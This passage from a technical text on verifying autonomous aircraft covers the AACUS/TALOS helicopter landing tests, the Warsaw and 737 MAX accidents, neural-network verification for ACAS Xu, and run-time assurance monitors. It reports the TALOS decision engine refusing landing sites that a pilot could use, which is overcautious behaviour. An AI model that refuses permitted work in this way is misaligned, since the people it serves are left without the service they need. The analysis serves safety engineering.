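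A model with numbers could include two simple statements:

- The circle is large enough: 1.5 × 53.67 ≤ 75.
- The calm field passes the wind assessment: 2 ≤ 0 ≤ 20.

Both are false, so a theorem prover would fail to prove them, but it could not show which number to change. The engineer would have to ask a pilot or look at flight data.

The first statement also works only if the rotor diameter comes from the aircraft's published data. An engineer who worked backwards from the 75-foot circle would enter 50 feet, and the prover would accept 1.5 × 50 ≤ 75.

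### Review by four commanders

Four naval commanders with the authority to decide when a pilot qualifies as a helicopter commander accepted Costello and Xu's protocol, provided that its assumptions were valid. They know the task far better than a software engineer does, so their approval is good evidence that the protocol covers the main things a commander considers. It is weaker evidence that the details are right, because the officers had helped to develop the requirements and were partly reviewing their own advice. Both questionable numbers remained in the published protocol after their review.

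The check also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job by relying on assumptions. One is that the decision engine can tell threatening obstacles from harmless ones. A commander could accept the protocol on that condition and still doubt that any existing machine meets it.

A more demanding review would use officers who had no part in writing the requirements. An engineer could compare their judgments of particular landing zones with the protocol's results. The engineer could also plant a wrong number, such as the 50-degree slope limit, to see how closely the officers read the limits.

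### The AACUS flight tests

AACUS, the UH-1 helicopter with the TALOS decision engine, shows how a system that met its written requirements performed when it had to land at real sites. Aurora Flight Sciences built TALOS to the requirements of a US Office of Naval Research contract. The tests took place in 2017 and 2018, before Costello and Xu published their specification, so the results cannot show whether that specification is right. However, the two systems share many checks and assumptions.

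The contract required a landing slope of less than 3 degrees, although the UH-1 can land on a 6-degree slope. The system also had to detect an obstacle the size of an 18-inch equipment case, monitor the landing spot until touchdown, and have an escape route. The tests did not evaluate elevation or power margin. The same safety pilot was on board for every flight.

Costello and colleagues later analysed 21 of the flights as if they had been the two stages of a military test programme:

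| | Scripted tests | Field tests |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
| Dates | December 2017 to January 2018 | April to May 2018 |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 or 47 |
| Obstacles | Mainly objects placed by the test team | Whatever was in the zones that Marines chose |
| Standard | The contract | Whether a qualified commander would agree |
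| Result | Passed | Not effective or suitable |

The paper reports 46 field landings, but its flight-by-flight table adds up to 47. The text also discusses flight 59F125, which the table omits. This may be the flight listed as 59F124, because that entry records that the safety pilot disagreed with the system about size and obstructions. The discrepancies are too small to affect the result.

In the scripted tests, the team put equipment cases in the landing area to see whether TALOS would choose a clear spot. They also drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. Costello and colleagues had set a pass mark of 25 landings with no safety problems. The system made 33 landings without violating the contract.

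TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a valid landing spot. On one flight, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both met all the programmed requirements, but the safety pilot took over and picked better places. Neither choice counted as a violation, because the contract did not require the best available spot.

The field tests were part of a large Marine exercise in the desert, and nobody had cleared the brush from the landing zones. On the first flight, TALOS accepted only two of the four zones it evaluated. The safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in a zone that TALOS rejected, though landing there would have taken judgement and close coordination among the crew.

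On a later flight, Marines followed standard procedure and marked the landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags. TALOS treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the safety pilot landed by hand. On another flight, Marines needed water at a site with a lot of foliage. A trained commander would have dismissed some of the foliage as harmless, but TALOS couldn't find an acceptable spot, and the safety pilot again had to land.

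The main cause was a rule that any object 11 inches high made the area around it unsuitable. Many of these objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds, which the wind from the rotor would have blown away. The rule added to an already large safety margin.

Costello and colleagues concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for the mission, and that the Navy would not clear it to fly the mission on its own. Senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders agreed unanimously that it did not meet their standard. Aurora had built it as a technology demonstration, not for operational use.

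The paper reports that none of TALOS's decisions would have been unsafe. About 80 landings are too few to rule out rare failures, but the observed problem was that the system refused to land where a pilot could. The scripted tests were unlikely to reveal this because the test team placed objects TALOS was supposed to avoid but none it was supposed to ignore. Placing a tumbleweed and a few sandbags at Quantico would have exposed the problem months earlier.

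### Questioning the assumptions

An engineer can find such test cases with van Lamsweerde's method of negating each assumption. One assumption in the landing specification is that the decision engine can keep monitoring the zone through touchdown. The negation is that something stops the engine from monitoring the zone before touchdown, such as dust that the rotor blows in front of the sensors.

The AACUS team worried beforehand that dust would block the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and trigger unnecessary wave-offs. So they chose several dusty zones for the first field flights, and found no problems. On a later flight, the helicopter landed itself in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout, when dust hides the ground completely. The assumption that lidar would work in dust held up well, at least for this lidar and this desert.

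The assumption about recognising obstacles can fail if the engine treats a harmless object as a threat, as TALOS did, or a threat as harmless. Raising the 11-inch limit would reduce the first kind of error but could increase the second. Costello and colleagues note that a thin bush may be acceptable where a small rock is not, so no height limit alone can separate harmless objects from threats.

Another assumption is that the planned escape route stays within the helicopter's limits. On one scripted flight, the UH-1 strayed outside the planned route because TALOS had not properly matched it to how the helicopter manoeuvres. The helicopter still escaped safely, but the same error between two buildings could be much more serious. A model that records only whether a valid escape route exists would not show the difference.

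### Warsaw

Two well-known cases, involving three accidents, show what can happen when software follows its logic but an assumption behind that logic is false. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its reversers stayed locked until both main landing gear legs were compressed. The official report, in a transcription published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes how this affected the crew.

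The pilots set the reverser levers to full when the aircraft was about 1,110 metres along the runway, but it travelled more than 400 metres further before the left leg touched down and unlocked the reversers. The crew could not override the lock. The reversers reached full power at about 1,900 metres, and the aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

The aircraft had touched down on one leg because the pilot was banking to counter a crosswind. An engineer might find this kind of circumstance by negating the assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both legs. Asking when an aircraft might land on one leg quickly brings a crosswind to mind.

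The report found that the aircraft was serviceable and attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions. It added that the design of the braking logic had also affected what the crew could do. One passage says that the 72-knot wheel-speed condition did not apply to the wheel brakes, but another says that the brakes started working only after the wheels reached that speed. An engineer studying the accident would have to check the aircraft's design documents to find out which is correct.

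### The Boeing 737 MAX

The second case involves MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If a sensor reported too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but if the reported angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

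On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS responded to the false reading as designed. It commanded the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor error of about 59 degrees activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

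The design of MCAS depended on assumptions about both the sensor and the pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that relying on a single sensor had made the system vulnerable. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within three seconds, a figure based on FAA guidance. The investigators said that such assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but proved incorrect, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

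Boeing had tested how pilots would respond, as the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In a simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier forces on the controls and noticed the nose dropping. Partly on this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

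The simulation did not include the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts would affect the pilots' responses.

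The assumption had some basis. A different crew faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they switched off the electric trim and flew to their destination using manual trim. But they did not respond in the way Boeing had assumed either, and the next crew never found that solution.

Boeing had planted the effect of a fault without its cause. An engineer could make the same mistake with the landing specification by setting SWEEP to "invalid" in a simulator and checking that the helicopter flies its escape route. The test might pass every time. In a real flight, SWEEP might become invalid because the lidar is failing. TALOS used its sensor data both to find obstacles and to plan the escape route, so the same fault could also make the escape route bad. To find this problem, the engineer would have to plant the fault in the lidar data.

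## What a check can show when the decision engine is nondeterministic

On an empty football field, Costello and Xu's decision engine may select any landing spot that passes all eight assessments, and nobody can predict which one. How such a component can be checked depends on where the unpredictability comes from.

### Four sources of unpredictability

In *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Cruz and colleagues call a property nondeterministic if it depends on unpredictable uncertainties. Engineers use the word for at least four things, and a single decision engine may combine them all.

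A specification can deliberately leave a choice open, such as where on a football field to land. All the logical checks still work in this case. A model checker explores every branch, and a theorem prover can reason about an arbitrary choice. The table check also works, because "land at any spot that passes" is a single outcome even though it covers many spots. Flight tests become less informative, since each landing tries only one of the permitted choices.

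Some route planners try random points because that is faster than examining every route. An engineer can still prove such a planner safe by ignoring the probabilities and assuming it could make any of the available choices. This can be too strict, because if one of 20 candidate spots is dangerous, the proof fails even if the planner almost never picks it. A repeated test may also give a different result unless engineers record the random numbers and replay them.

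A learned function, such as a neural network, is a formula with thousands or millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit data. If the network stops learning before the flight, it is deterministic, because the same input always produces the same output. It is still hard to predict, because nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave, and a small change in the input may change the decision. Tests are repeatable, but a correct answer on one camera image is weak evidence about a slightly different image. Proofs about the rest of the aircraft still hold if they allow for any output from the network, but proving something about the network itself requires special tools.

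Timing and hardware can make one program behave in several ways. Ten messages can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and a model checker covers them only if the model includes them. Rounding can also change a decision near a limit, such as one in the rule for keeping aircraft well clear. In double-precision arithmetic, the order of addition can affect rounding, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A proof that assumes exact arithmetic still applies if the limit includes a margin larger than the rounding error.

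### Checking every permitted choice

For all four, the central rule is to prove that every permitted choice in every reachable state leads to a safe state. An engineer usually does this with an invariant I. With A for permitted inputs and R for permitted steps, as in the realizability check, the formula

I(s) ∧ A(s, x) ∧ R(s, x, s′) → I(s′)

has to be true for every s, x and s′. If I also holds at the start and excludes every accident, no sequence of permitted choices can cause one, however long the flight lasts.

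Realizability requires only one good output for each input, because an engineer could build a controller that always gives it. With a nondeterministic engine, every permitted output has to be good, because the engine might give any of them. But if the rules permit no step at all, the formula above is trivially true, and only the realizability check will reveal the problem.

The football field example shows how one proof can cover thousands of choices. The area between the 15-yard lines is 210 feet long and 160 feet wide, and it contains no obstacles. If the engine keeps the centre of its 75-foot circle at least 37.5 feet from every edge of this area, the circle stays inside the area and therefore contains no obstacles either. This argument covers about 11,500 centres on a one-foot grid, and all the points between them, without testing them individually.

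Testing is much weaker here. Suppose a software mistake makes 20 of those 11,500 spots dangerous, and the engine is equally likely to pick any of the 11,500. A hundred test landings would have about an 84% chance of missing all 20 dangerous spots.

The invariant has to look ahead, because a choice that is harmless now can leave no good choice later. For example, a helicopter can descend between two buildings without hitting anything, but have no way out if the wind rises. The landing specification therefore requires a valid escape route all the way down.

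### An engine that never lands

This kind of proof shows only what the aircraft will not do, because the rule excludes bad choices but does not require the engine to make any particular good one.

Consider an engine that always proposes to land under the goalposts. Nothing in the specification dictates which zone it should propose. On each attempt:

1. In state A, fuel is above bingo, so the engine moves to state B.
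2. In state B, it proposes the goalposts. The obstruction assessment fails, so SWEEP is invalid and the engine goes back to state A.
3. It repeats this until fuel falls below bingo, and then returns to base.

Every step this engine takes is in Costello and Xu's list of transitions, so it satisfies the landing specification. The helicopter never lands in a bad zone. The engine also satisfies the rule that a helicopter with low fuel must be heading home within two steps. The published state machine breaks that rule, but this engine never reaches the states where the fuel checks are missing. Adding a requirement that the helicopter eventually lands or returns to base would not rule out this engine, because the helicopter does return to base.

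Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give a similar example in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). An automated air traffic control system can keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They recommend that regulators also specify how busy a system should be, for example by requiring it to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time.

For the helicopter, the rule might be that the engine must go through all the candidate zones while it has fuel, without proposing any zone twice. With 20 candidates, it would find a suitable zone within 20 attempts if there was one and the fuel lasted. A model checker can verify this, but the result depends on more assumptions than the safety proof does, because a deer or a gust can interrupt any approach, and a sensor that reports obstacles everywhere will prevent the helicopter from landing.

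Paul and colleagues encountered the same difference in a protocol that lets aircraft agree on which of them may enter a block of airspace. The protocol guarantees that they never agree on two different proposals. To prove that the aircraft eventually agree on one, the researchers had to assume that a working aircraft eventually gets a proposal through to enough other working aircraft without interruption.

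### When the sensors are wrong

The landing proof concerns the result of the obstruction assessment, not the obstruction itself. Suppose 1 zone in 1,000 contains a dangerous obstruction, and the sensors miss 1 obstruction in 100. Then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

so about 1 landing in 100,000 meets an obstacle. The theorem "the helicopter never lands in a zone that fails the obstruction assessment" remains true on that landing, because the zone passed.

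Repeated looks can make this figure better or worse. If the engine must approve the zone on two separate looks and its errors are independent, it misses only 1 obstruction in 10,000. But a thin wire that the lidar cannot detect from one angle may be equally hard to detect from the next, and then the second look adds almost nothing.

Repeated attempts make the engine more likely to accept an obstructed zone. Costello and Xu intend the engine to evaluate other zones after a rejection, but their list of transitions does not prevent it from trying the same one again. If it evaluated one obstructed zone ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it would have a 9.6% chance of accepting the zone at least once. An engineer who checked only the logic would not detect this increase.

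### Adding probabilities

*Probabilistic model checking* extends the search of a model by giving each step a probability, so the checker can calculate how likely the system is to reach a bad state. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) was an early study that applied one such checker, PRISM, to an autonomous drone. It took the figures for each action from small simulations.

Suppose the helicopter has fuel for three attempts. The chances of an obstruction and of missing it are as above, and the engine also wrongly rejects 40% of clear zones. Each attempt has three possible results:

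| Result of one attempt | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lands in a clear zone | 0.999 × 0.6 | 0.59940 |
| Lands on an obstruction | 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Rejects the zone and tries again | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.40059 |

A second attempt happens only after one rejection, and a third only after two, so the probability of landing on an obstruction during the mission is

0.00001 × (1 + 0.40059 + 0.40059²) ≈ 0.0000156

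or about 1 in 64,000. The helicopter goes home without landing on 0.40059³, or 6.4%, of missions. The false alarms have raised the risk. They cause the engine to evaluate more zones for each landing, and every additional zone is another chance to miss something.

This model has no free choices. Suppose instead that the engine can search either in farmland, where 1 zone in 1,000 is obstructed, or in scrubland, where 1 in 50 is. If it always searches in scrubland, the same calculation gives about 1 in 3,200. If a random planner picks either with equal probability on each attempt, the result is about 1 in 6,100. But if the specification leaves the choice open, we have no probability to put into the model. The checker then reports the best and worst results over all possible ways of choosing, which are 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 3,200. An official should use the worst result unless there is evidence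 of how the engine chooses.

As Chakraborty and colleagues explain, engineers can write such limits as requirements in FRET, which translates them into a probabilistic logic instead of ordinary temporal logic.

The hard part is obtaining the probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Analysing the network, the camera and the weather together would be extremely difficult, so the researchers replaced them all with a table of measured errors from 11,108 images. These are the figures for heading, which they divided into three ranges:

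| True heading range | Images | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

PRISM combined these figures with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by moving more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turn more than 35 degrees away from that line. The size of the model does not depend on the size of the network, so the method would also work for a much larger network.

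The 0% in the table means that the network in the model can never mistake range 1 for range 2, but the evidence is only that the real network did not do so in 2,101 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the final probability from the number of images used to estimate each percentage.

The results assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change, so a table measured in sunshine is poor evidence about performance in snow. The model also draws a new error at each step, based only on the aircraft's current position and heading. In reality, a shadow across the centre line could cause the same error for several seconds, which seems more likely to take an aircraft off the taxiway than scattered errors would.

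### Neural networks that issue turn advisories

Researchers can check the network itself if it has few inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that advises turns for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls it the oldest benchmark in the field.

The networks save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tables of scores needed hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the turn table shrunk by a factor of about 180 exceeded 2 gigabytes, while recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. The aircraft selects one based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. That network takes five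 numbers, including the distance to the intruder and both speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

The engineers who designed the system wrote properties for the networks. One is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Each network has 300 neurons. A neuron adds up its inputs with different weights and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. So each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear formula. A tool could check each pattern separately, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ of them.

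Modern tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. For a given range of inputs, they work out the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, and from these the range of the final scores. If "clear of conflict" cannot have the best score for any input in the range, the property holds. The bounds may be too loose to show this. For example, if two neurons both output x when x is positive and zero otherwise, their difference is always zero. But for x between −1 and 1, a tool that considers each neuron separately finds only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference between −1 and 1. The tool then splits the problem into the case where x is positive and the case where it is not, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

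The first solver for these networks, Reluplex, appeared in 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the competition, tools check four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2025, they had 116 seconds for each problem.

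In the 2026 competition, three of the 13 tools solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One of the three, Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second overall. Networks of this size are no longer very hard to verify, but larger ones still are. On a set of problems with image-recognition networks, chosen to be challenging, the best tool solved 63%.

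A "proved" result from one of these tools can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The overall winner received one penalty, and an early prototype called Agate received 955. This is a good reason to run more than one tool, or to use a tool that outputs a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways of shortening such proofs on several benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

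Rounding also caused disputes. In earlier years, the judges accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and both could be right. In 2026, the input had to meet the stated conditions exactly, and the judges ran every network on fixed software. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still appear or disappear on a different computer. An engineer should therefore check the network as it will run on the aircraft's processor.

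It would help to know how much of the input range the 47 failures affect. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network breaks a property, given how likely each input is. The paper tests its method on an ACAS Xu property that forbids "clear of conflict" in certain situations.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

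Each of the 186 problems concerns a single run of a network. If the network advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, the property holds, even if the turn is too slow or the network cancels it a second later. To show that the aircraft avoid each other, researchers must analyse the *closed loop*, in which the advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new position becomes the next input.

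Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by working backwards from collisions. They made the task as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all the near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, into small blocks.
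2. For each block and each advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and discard the ones where they would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every block runs out of earlier positions, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path leads back to 60,760 feet, the networks can guide an aircraft from a safe distance into a near collision. Bak and Tran found such paths, then made the grid finer until they had examples in which the original networks also led to a near collision without rounding.

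This is strong evidence against those networks, since real sensors, pilots and intruders would only make the task harder. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result is not evidence that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. Bak and Tran also showed that the version with rounded inputs was safe if the aircraft's own speed stayed within stricter limits. But they checked for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft can pass through each other's 500-foot zone in less time.

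Other researchers have proved closed-loop properties for simplified open-source versions called HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near collision under a neural network, which was slightly higher than the figure for the original table. Part of the difference may come from the method, which deliberately overestimates the network's risk so that the bound is guaranteed.

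Christensen and colleagues run a network on every point in the table and list the correct advisory for each point where it is wrong, so they don't need to prove that the network is right everywhere. In flight, the computer checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. For HCAS, they checked 40 networks on 53,792 points each. The best designs agreed with the table on at least 97% of points, and the list corrected the rest. Together, the networks and the list took up almost a thousand times less space than the HCAS table.

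The result is exact at every stored point, but a real aircraft will usually be between points, which this check does not cover. The check also shows only that the system matches the table. Jeannin and colleagues found dangerous advice in the table for an earlier version of ACAS X, and a perfect copy would have included it. HCAS is also limited to encounters in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

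### Language models

A language model that directs an aircraft is hard to predict because it is a learned function, it usually samples its words partly at random, and rounding on different hardware can change its output. Its input is also text of almost any length, whereas the networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark take five numbers, so a proof about every possible input looks much harder than anything in that benchmark.

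Researchers have mostly tested such models instead. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller in realistic conversations. The best one scored 0.31 on a measure of shared wording, where 1 would be an identical transcript. That score alone means little, since a controller can give the same instruction in different words. More worryingly, showing the models a worked transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the human but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. Errors also accumulated, as all the models did better when given the true conversation so far than when given one that included their own earlier replies. The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for tasks such as drafting routine transmissions. Stronger models may do better, but even a good test score would not be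 a proof.

*PilotBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict an aircraft's path while respecting safety limits. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) trains models on simulated examples that follow the rules for keeping small drones apart. It lists recurring problems in earlier work, including sensitivity to the wording of prompts, invented information and slow responses. Slow responses are a safety problem because even a correct instruction may arrive too late.

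With the all-choices rule, an engineer can avoid the difficulty of analysing the model by assuming that it might propose anything and proving that the aircraft carries out only proposals that pass a check. In *SAGE-LLM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make decisions for a drone and test each action with a *control barrier function*. The function gives every state a number that is positive when the drone is safe, and the check rejects actions that would let the number fall too fast to stay above zero. Such a proof does not depend on the model's ability, but it does depend on correct information about where the obstacles are.

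### What a clean test record can add

Perception errors and the behaviour of large networks leave probabilities that only observation can supply, and there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose each landing has the same probability p of an unsafe event, independently of the others. The probability of n landings with no such event is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a statistician rejects that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives satisfies

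(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The AACUS helicopter made about 79 autonomous landings without an unsafe decision. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of unsafe decisions as high as 3/79, or about 4% (1 landing in 26). Supporting the figure of 1 in 100,000 from the obstruction example would take 300,000 landings without an unsafe decision. Supporting a figure of one in a billion would take about 3 billion, which a fleet making 1,000 landings a day would need more than 8,000 years to complete.

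Even these numbers are optimistic, because landings are rarely independent. Ten landings among the same bushes provide less information than ten landings at different sites. A change to the software can also make earlier landings irrelevant. A simulator could run 3 billion landings, but that would bound the failure rate only in the simulator, where the sensors make no errors except those programmed into them.

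Combining a proof with tests requires fewer tests than testing alone. Suppose a survey has established that no more than 1 zone in 1,000 is obstructed, and an engineer has proved that the helicopter never lands in a zone that fails the assessment. Engineers then need to test only how often the sensors miss an obstruction. About 300 tests on obstructed zones, with no misses, would bound that rate at 1%. Together with the survey, this would limit landings in obstructed zones to 1 in 100,000, the same bound that 300,000 ordinary landings without a failure would support. The test obstructions must resemble those the helicopter will meet in service, because 300 tests with equipment cases on a mown field would show very little about how well the sensors detect wires.

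## Enforcing the specification in flight

A proof that covers every permitted choice holds in flight only if something on board blocks all others. *Run-time assurance* does this with a monitor, which checks an unproven controller throughout the flight and switches to a trusted one before the aircraft breaks a limit. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the trusted controller work, and both can be much simpler than the unproven controller.

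The idea goes back to the "Simplex" architecture of the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can change the unproven controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof makes no assumptions about that controller.

### The five parts

In the landing task, the parts would be:

- **Unproven controller:** the decision engine.
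- **Input monitor:** a check on sensor data before the other trusted parts use it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares related measurements. If the helicopter's position changes by 50 m in a second while its measured speed is 2 m/s, one of the two is wrong.
- **Safety monitor:** a program that compares the helicopter's state with its limits and selects which controller is in charge.
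- **Switch:** a component that passes on the commands of the selected controller and no other.
- **Trusted backup:** a simple controller that flies the escape route.

The unproven controller can also be a person. The best-known system of this kind, described below, takes control from a fighter pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

### What has to be proved

An aircraft that is within a limit now may still be unsafe, because it may be moving too fast to stay within it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but which no driver could stop in time. They therefore distinguish the allowed states, in which the aircraft has broken no limit, from the safe states, in which the backup can still keep it from ever breaking one.

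Engineers have to prove three things:

1. **The monitor acts in time.** Whatever the unproven controller does before the backup takes effect, the aircraft is still in a safe state at that moment.
2. **The backup can recover.** From every state in which it may take over, it keeps the aircraft within its limits for as long as it stays in control.
3. **Switching back is safe.** The monitor returns control only in states where it could still intervene in time again.

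Suppose a helicopter must not cross the edge of a marked area. It is flying towards the edge at 2 m/s, the backup takes effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor detects a problem, and the helicopter can brake at 1 m/s². The distance it needs is

2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 m

so the monitor must act at least 3 m before the edge. At 4 m/s the distance is 2 + 8 = 10 m, so the monitor has to take speed into account.

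The 3 m figure assumes that the helicopter holds its speed during the delay, but the unproven controller might accelerate it towards the edge at 1 m/s² for that half-second. The helicopter would then cover 1.125 m, reach 2.5 m/s and need another 3.125 m to stop, so the margin has to be 4.25 m. Errors in the measured position and gusts from behind would increase the required margin further.

The same example shows why switching back needs its own proof. If the monitor acts at exactly 3 m and the helicopter holds its speed, the helicopter stops at the edge. The first formula gives a stationary helicopter a stopping distance of zero, so a monitor using it would hand control back. If the decision engine then accelerated forwards, the helicopter would end up 0.25 m over the edge before the backup could stop it. One solution is to have the backup fly several metres back into the area before the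 monitor releases control. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design, because the backup stays in charge until it meets a separate release condition. It also prevents rapid switching, which can wear out the actuators.

For a real aircraft, engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the onboard computer simulate the backup manoeuvre several times a second. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but it gets less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Each simulated manoeuvre also has to end somewhere the aircraft can stay. A helicopter can hover or land, while an aeroplane might fly in a circle clear of obstacles.

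If the computer fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one it found. The program that searches for paths therefore doesn't have to be reliable, as long as a trusted program checks each path before the aircraft depends on it.

### Refuelling behind a tanker

After their work on landing, Costello and Xu proposed a way to use run-time assurance to clear an unmanned Navy aircraft to refuel in the air (*Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, 2023). The tanker trails a hose that ends in a 24-inch-wide basket, called a drogue, with an 8-inch coupler at its centre. The receiving aircraft has to push the tip of its fuel probe into the coupler with less than 4 inches of error.

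The aircraft starts from the pre-contact position, 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. From there, two limits apply:

- **Corridor of autonomy:** a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet that extends 10 feet in front of and behind the best refuelling point. Satellite navigation fixes its position relative to the tanker. The vision system may identify something as the drogue only if it is inside the corridor, which stops it from steering towards the tanker's exhaust nozzles.
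- **Cone of happiness:** a cone that widens backwards from the edge of the coupler. The aircraft may steer itself only while the tip of its probe is inside the cone.

The monitor tracks the tip's current position and projects where it will be. If the tip is about to leave the cone, the aircraft slows down and returns to the pre-contact position, where it can try again. Projecting ahead matters because a sideways drift of one foot per second would move the tip 6 inches in half a second, more than the permitted error.

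The Navy's current process requires tests under all possible conditions to establish what a system will do. Costello and Xu argue that this would take too much time and money for an autonomous system, and that officials could instead judge the aircraft on evidence of what it *will not* do.

The paper leaves emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion for later work. It also has no flight-test data, which are needed to set the cone's dimensions. Without those dimensions, nobody can calculate whether the monitor would act in time.

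The sensor limitations may be the most serious gap. Costello and Xu assume that satellite navigation is accurate to within 4 inches, which would use up the entire error permitted at the coupler. The aircraft therefore needs its cameras for the final approach, and the cone is fixed to the drogue position that the cameras estimate. If that estimate is two feet too far left, so is the cone, and the monitor could approve an approach that misses. The corridor would not detect this error if the false position was still within its 5-foot radius.

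### The ASTM standard

In 2021, ASTM published F3269-21, a general standard for this kind of design. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* covers functions not developed to normal aviation standards, such as machine-learning software or parts made for cars. It calls the unproven controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function".

Designers derive their requirements in three steps. For the helicopter near the edge, these might be:

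1. **Create requirements for the run-time assurance system, using the standard's guidance.** The standard says that the designer shall set a threshold at which the backup takes over. The designer writes that the monitor shall select the backup within 4.25 m of the edge at 2 m/s, and gives a formula for other speeds.
2. **Put them in the specification of the larger system, here the helicopter.** This specification also has to require a delay of no more than 0.5 seconds and braking of at least 1 m/s².
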